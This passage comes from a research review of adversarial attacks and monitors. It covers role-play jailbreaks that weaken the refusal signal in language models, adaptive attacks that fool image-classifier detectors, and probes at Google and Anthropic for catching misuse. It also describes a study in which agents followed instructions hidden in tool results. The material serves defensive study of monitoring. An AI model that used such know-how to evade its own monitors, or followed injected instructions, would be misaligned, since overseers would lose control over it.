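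Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with benign ones on the same topic and put both into the same role-play prompts. Let r be the difference between the average harmful and benign states for plain requests, and δ the same difference under role-play. They measured how much of the original difference remained:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

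A value of 1 means that the difference has kept its full strength along the original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains there. These are the late-layer results for three models on one of their two sets of requests:

| Tokens measured | Role-play removed the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| The request itself | 0.75 to 0.80 | not given here |
| The start of the answer | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

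The values at the request are high partly because these models process text from left to right, so nothing placed after a request can affect the states of the request's own tokens. The last column shows that most of the difference had disappeared by the start of the answer, even when the model still refused. Successful jailbreaks reduced it further, but the gap between successful and failed jailbreaks is much smaller than the gap between the request and the start of the answer.

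Editing the states gives stronger evidence that the weakening matters. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back at the start of the answer, the best settings restored refusal in 100% of cases, though they built and tested this edit on the same requests.

A related edit, which reversed the average effect of the role-play scenario, also increased refusal on held-out requests. But it made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edited states clearly influence refusal, but editing them this way doesn't restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

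Models that write out their reasoning before answering can lose the refusal signal even later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes several such models in which a probe detects a strong refusal signal during the reasoning, but the signal drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

### One direction is not the whole representation

These findings resemble Fort and Lakshminarayanan's result that attacking an image changed the final answer while most intermediate layers kept the original class. They are much weaker evidence that a decision can flip while the representation as a whole barely changes.

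In Llama 3, each state contains 4,096 numbers, and a harmfulness score reduces them to one, so two states can have the same score and still differ. Suppose a much smaller model has the state (3, 4, 0) for a plain request and (3, 0, 4) for a jailbreak, and the first number is the harmfulness score. Both states have a harmfulness score of 3, but their cosine similarity is only 0.36.

The researcher also chooses the direction, and this choice can change the result. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) looked for a refusal direction in twelve models, produced by four final training runs on each of three base models. The best combination of layer and token position gave a valid direction in only five of the twelve. A signal that seems to vanish in one model may therefore be present at another layer or token position.

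Even the sign of the score can depend on how researchers derive the harmfulness direction. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a set of harmful prompts scored as safe with a direction derived from answer tokens, but as strongly harmful with one derived from prompt tokens. Scores from both directions fell similarly at particular points in the model's reasoning, so changes in a score may be more reliable than its absolute level.

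The inputs also differ from adversarial images. A jailbreak may add whole paragraphs or completely reword the request, so the internal change can't be judged against a small, fixed limit on the input change. A jailbreak that keeps the original request word for word is closer to Subramanya and colleagues' patches, which leave most of the image unchanged. It isn't very surprising then that the model's internal states still contain information about the request, since it remains in the text.

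### Concept readings that change too easily

Experiments with sparse autoencoders, the tools Gorton and Lewis used to count active features in an image classifier, show nearly the opposite problem. The concepts an analyst reads from a model can change while much of the underlying information stays the same. In language models, analysts label each feature by looking at texts that activate it, then use the list of active features to infer which concepts are present.

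Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked the concept readings that sparse autoencoders give for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models by replacing or adding a single token. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the overlap between the most active features before and after the change fell to roughly 20 to 30%. For comparison, the researchers had selected pairs of unrelated texts with an overlap below 30%, so by this measure, changing one token altered a text's concept reading about as much as swapping in an unrelated text. Attacks meant to switch off a particular feature succeeded about 90% of the time.

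To check whether the models' internal states had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise a broad property of each text, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a review was positive. The share of texts that the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points under attack. The researchers also read the models' summaries of some original and altered texts, and found that the new token rarely affected the summaries.

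This is reasonable evidence that the broad property survived, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how far the models' states moved or how often the models' answers changed. Some of the texts were also only five to ten tokens long. If a headline about oil prices becomes one about wheat prices, a probe for business news should still respond, but a feature for oil should switch off.

Their test with synonyms partly addresses this objection. Replacing one word with a synonym still reduced the overlap to between 66% and 73%, so the readings can change without much change in meaning. However, none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off in that test.

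Cutoffs can make small changes look large. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two, and a paraphrase changes three features' scores from (0.90, 0.51, 0.50) to (0.90, 0.50, 0.51). The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is 0.9999, but the third feature replaces the second, so half of the reported concepts change.

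Li and colleagues' overlap measure has a similar cutoff. It counts only the most active features and ignores how close the others came, so it can exaggerate a change, as Ghorbani and colleagues' rankings of important pixels can. Comparing the features' full scores before the cutoff is applied would show how much of the apparent instability comes from features that were already near the cutoff.

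## Tests of monitors that read internal states

A monitor can use a network's internal states to look for an attack in three ways. An anomaly monitor raises an alarm when a state looks unlike those of normal inputs. A content monitor reads a property from the state, such as the input's true class or whether a request is harmful. A consistency monitor raises an alarm when readings from two layers conflict, or when a layer's reading conflicts with the network's output. Comparing a content monitor's reading with the network's output makes it a consistency monitor.

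How far a successful attack moves the state has opposite consequences for these monitors:

| Monitor | The state barely moves | The state moves to the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Misses the attack, because the state still looks normal | Has a chance if the state differs from those of real members of that class |
| Content | May still read the original class | Reads the wrong class, in agreement with the output |
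| Consistency | May detect that the state and the output disagree | Has a chance if earlier layers still indicate the original class |

In the invented malware detector, both attacks left the malicious file's internal state within 0.5 of a class centre, so an anomaly monitor that raises an alarm at distances above 1 would miss them. The distance readout, used as a content monitor, would differ from the classifier's output after the weaker attack but match it after the stronger one.

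Siddiqui and Breuel observed that, in real networks, an attack can also move the internal state to a region where no clean inputs fall. Anomaly monitors have their best chance of detecting an attack in these cases.

### The missing clean copy

Georgiades and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use the stability they measured in the firmware detector, flagging a file for an analyst when its prediction changes but its concept scores stay stable. They didn't test such a monitor. The comparison requires both a clean and an attacked copy of each file, which they had in their experiment. A deployed detector usually receives only one copy, so it has no earlier prediction or concept scores to compare against.

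Sometimes a reference exists, such as the manufacturer's original file or a previous firmware version still stored on the device. Comparing bytes with the exact original reveals any tampering, so no neural network is needed. The previous version is a more interesting reference because a new release is supposed to differ from it.

But comparing a file with its previous version doesn't help with the most dangerous attack. Suppose version 1 is benign and version 2 contains malware disguised so that the detector labels it benign. The prediction doesn't change, so the monitor has nothing to flag. Now suppose version 2 instead contains undisguised malware in a small part of an otherwise unchanged file, and the detector catches it. The prediction changes but the concept scores may hardly change, so the monitor would flag a correct detection as a possible attack.

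The monitor could help when an attack makes a harmless file look malicious, which accounted for nearly all of the errors in the firmware experiment. Its users would still need to know how much concept scores normally vary between releases. Georgiades and colleagues compared only clean files with their attacked copies, so a cosine similarity of 0.98 might be just as common after a routine update.

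### Detection when the attacker ignores the monitor

Most detectors compare an input with many other clean inputs, so they don't need a clean copy of it. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues built two detectors of this kind in 2018. The first finds the training images whose activations at one layer are closest to those of a new image and uses them to score how trustworthy the classifier's answer is. The second records how far the new image's activations are from reference points for the classes at each layer of the network.

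Carrara and colleagues report that the first detector filtered out most of the wrong answers that common attacks produced, and that the second improved on it. However, the attacker in these tests knew nothing about the detector, and the researchers left testing against attackers who know about it to future work.

Other nearest-neighbour detectors did much worse in a later comparison. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors by AUC, the probability that a random attacked input gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. On CIFAR-10, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which compares a new input's activations with stored ones, had an AUC of 62% against FGSM and 52% against AutoAttack. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, its AUC was 89% against FGSM and 69% against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

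Yun and colleagues based their own detector on how an attack's effect grows inside the network. For a clean input and an altered copy, let d_k be the squared distance between their states at layer k, divided by the number of features. The growth at the next step is approximately

$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

The exact formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The limit for each step was the average of this growth under harmless changes (random crops, horizontal flips and noise) plus three standard deviations. The evaluation then applied four attacks to twelve combinations of image dataset and network.

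On average, 87.5% of the attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. The largest A_k made up about 70% of the sum over all steps. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the largest growth usually came at the last step, from the final representation to the class scores. In the CIFAR-100 networks and the ImageNet ResNets, it usually came between the last two main stages. These results fit the late amplification seen in other image classifiers. But in two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, the largest growth usually came at the first step.

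The contrast with harmless changes may partly reflect how large each change is at the input. Flipping a picture changes most of its pixels a lot, so the later states have less room to move further apart in relative terms. An attack starts with a tiny change that can grow by a much larger factor. Yun and colleagues also don't report how concentrated the growth is for harmless changes, so there is no baseline to compare the 70% with.

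Measuring growth this way requires the clean copy, so the detector uses two substitutes. The first is a set of small networks trained only on clean images to reconstruct earlier states from the final one. If an attack makes the final state inconsistent with the earlier ones, the reconstruction errors should rise, often at just a few layers. The second slightly transforms the input and checks whether the output changes by an unusually large amount compared with the internal states. The designers train the transformations so that they hardly affect the output for clean images.

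These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | FGSM | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 61.6% | 52.1% | 59.5% |
| BEYOND, which uses a large additional network | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Reconstruction test | 99.9% | 99.99% | 85.4% |
| Output test | 97.5% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Both tests combined | 99.9% | 99.99% | 96.0% |

The combined detector is about as good as BEYOND on the first two attacks and adds roughly an eighth as many parameters. Its results look less impressive at a fixed threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, it caught 99.3% of PGD images, but 88.9% of AutoAttack images and 84.8% of FGSM images. In another FGSM test, lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% reduced detection to 57.7%.

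The AutoAttack figures are also inconsistent. Even at a false-alarm rate of 50%, the detector caught only 93.9% of AutoAttack images. This result and those at lower false-alarm rates limit the AUC to about 96%, yet the table gives 99.99% for the same classifier and nominally the same budget. The two results may come from different sets of attacked images or different versions of the detector. Either way, the near-perfect AUC is a poor guide to how many attacks the detector would catch.

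### Detection when the attacker targets the monitor

An adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier and avoid an alarm with the same altered input. Yun and colleagues therefore start with images that the classifier gets right and count the defence as successful if the classifier is still right after the attack or the detector raises an alarm. They used Orthogonal-PGD, an existing attack on the classifier and the detector together, and compared their combined detector with five others on CIFAR-10. These are the success rates of the defences with false alarms set to 5%:

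| Detector | Budget 0.01 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| SID | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| Both tests combined | 75.4% | 33.7% |

The four detectors at the top date from 2019 to 2021, and all failed completely at the larger budget. BEYOND had an AUC of about 99% against static attacks but protected fewer than one image in seven.

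Another attack directly targeted the new detector's combined score and reduced the detector's success rate to between 20.7% and 23.4%. A monitor that flagged 5% of inputs at random would be expected to score 5% even if the classifier got every attacked image wrong. The detector still does better than that, but it loses most of the protection it gave against static attacks.

The remaining protection may come from a conflict between the attacker's two aims, fooling the classifier and lowering the reconstruction score. Yun and colleagues examined 1,000 images on which PGD had fooled the classifier. For 99.8% of them, the direction that made the classifier more wrong pointed partly against the direction that lowered the reconstruction score. The median cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.76. A small step toward one aim therefore usually moves the attacker away from the other,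 though a longer search may find an input that satisfies both.

The detector works much better with an adversarially trained classifier. In one test, the two together withstood 93% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a separate comparison, adding the detector raised a classifier's accuracy under attack from 55.9% to 83.1%, so the classifier itself provides much of the robustness.

Yun and colleagues list stronger attacks on the detector and repeated attempts from different starting points among the tests still to be done. A better attack removed most of the robustness reported for the vote among layers, so the figures from Yun and colleagues are best read as upper limits.

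Monitors that check attribution maps face the same problem, since attackers can flip the class and keep the original map almost unchanged.

#### Why robust detection implies robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a general reason to doubt large claims about detectors. Suppose a classifier and its monitor together withstand every attack of size up to ε on a clean input x, meaning that they classify x correctly without an alarm and, for any altered copy within ε of x, either give the right class or raise an alarm.

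We can use this system to build a classifier that needs no monitor and withstands every attack of size up to ε/2. Given an attacked input z, the new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that raises no alarm, then outputs its class. The search always succeeds because the original input x is within ε/2 of z and raises no alarm. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x, and it raises no alarm, so its class must be right.

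The same argument applies to each image separately, so a monitored system that truly protected 90% of ImageNet images at 8/255 would imply that a classifier could reach 90% accuracy at 4/255. The strongest of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested had at most 62.3% accuracy at that budget. The argument also applies to monitors that read internal states, because those states depend only on the input.

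The word "nearly" in the title refers to two limitations of the new classifier. It withstands attacks only half as large, and its search is too long for anyone to run. With a budget of 4 on the usual brightness scale, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine values, so the number of possible pictures has more than 2,900 digits. A fast, robust monitor could therefore exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust. The argument gives good reason to doubt a detector that seems far more robust than any known classifier, but it doesn't prove that the detector fails.

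### Probes in deployed language models

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic researchers both described probes meant to detect misuse of commercial language models. These probes monitor content for harmful requests or answers rather than small changes to an image. Their main advantage is that running the probe is the only extra computation, since the language model already computes the activations while processing a request.

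Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They set the alarm threshold on separate data, giving false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. This table compares their selected probe with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge:

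| Inputs | Selected probe | Simple linear probe | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short harmful requests | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts with a harmful request | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
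| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Harmful requests rewritten by another model | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The simple probe misses almost every harmful request in a very long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1, the average is about −1, which hides the harmful signal present in the individual scores. The selected probe instead averages the scores over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

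Kramár and colleagues say that their probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The saving is clear, but their main results table doesn't support the claim about accuracy. The weighted error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.64% for the selected probe. The two did better together than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. In the combined system, the probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Gemini.

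Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, so attackers can evade activation monitors in language models too.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange between a user and the model. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier.

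On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. It used about a fortieth as much compute as running one large classifier on everything, and about an eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

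These results describe the whole system, so they don't show how well the probe works on its own. If harmful requests are rare, 0.05% is roughly the highest possible false-alarm rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed.

Searching for jailbreaks gives some evidence about which attacks a monitor misses, but the results depend on who is searching. In the official tests of the earlier two-stage system without probes, no jailbreak got fully detailed answers to every question either. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside those tests did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

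### Few attacks and many alarms

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most of a monitor's alarms false. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless inputs, or 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

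| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 90 | 64% |

By this arithmetic, a detector with the 5% false-alarm rate common in research papers would raise more than 50 false alarms for every attack it catches. An operator who blocked every flagged input would mostly block ordinary users.

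This is why both companies' researchers pass suspicious cases to a second check that takes more computation. If that check also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it flags 81 real attacks and about 10 harmless inputs. Nearly 90% of the remaining alarms are real, but the two stages together miss 19 attacks instead of 10. The benefit may also be smaller in practice, because the second classifier may wrongly flag the same harmless questions as the first probe.

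### What a sound test has to report

A test should report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate that is tolerable in practice, because a monitor can have a high AUC and still detect nothing at that rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an example with a language-model agent, a model that uses software tools to complete tasks. Attackers had hidden instructions in the tools' results, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

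A monitor can have a high AUC and still miss every attack when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose every attack scores 5, and of 100 harmless inputs, 94 score 1 and six score 10. The AUC is 0.94, because an attack outscores a random harmless input 94% of the time. But any threshold low enough to catch the attacks also raises at least six false alarms, so the monitor catches no attacks if its false-alarm rate is limited to 5%.

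Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and considers 38 too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the problem also appeared in milder form on two other benchmarks. Monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94, but caught only 64% and 72% of positive cases at their 5% thresholds.

A monitor's false-alarm rate has to be measured on new data. In the agent experiment, two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Yun and colleagues' image detector was close to its 5% target on ordinary clean images, at 5.6%, but raised false alarms on 35% of noisy images and 79% of heavily pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on similarly altered non-adversarial images brought both rates back to about 5%, but an operator can do that only after noticing that the inputs have changed.

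Setting a threshold also requires enough clean examples. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most α, an operator needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent clean cases. That is 59 for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. With the minimum number, the threshold has to be the highest score among the clean cases, so the monitor may catch very few attacks. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent clean cases, too few to guarantee even 10%, and Gao reports no working threshold for it.

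It also matters what counts as one case. A monitor that checks an agent's task ten times has ten chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

For 20 checks, it is 64%. If a single alarm stops the task, the test should report false alarms per task.

A test should also compare the probe with a monitor that sees only the text. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information that the full input lacks. Activations may make that information much easier to use, or usable with much less computation, and they substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two of Gao's four benchmarks. Without the comparison, we can't tell whether a high score comes from something a simple text filter would also catch.

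A security test needs an attacker who knows about the monitor, and it should count an input as a successful attack only if it causes the wrong answer without raising an alarm. The same table should report the classifier's accuracy without the monitor, so that readers can see what the monitor adds. Yun and colleagues also ran a trial-and-error attack, which their system withstood in 97.6% of cases. But that attack ignored the detector's score, so it is a static test of the monitor.

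None of these tests reports its results by how far each successful attack moved the internal state relative to the between-class baseline. Researchers would also need that breakdown to test the claim about stable representations and vulnerable decisions. If the table of monitors is right, content monitors should catch more of the attacks that barely move the state, and anomaly monitors should catch more of those that move it far.
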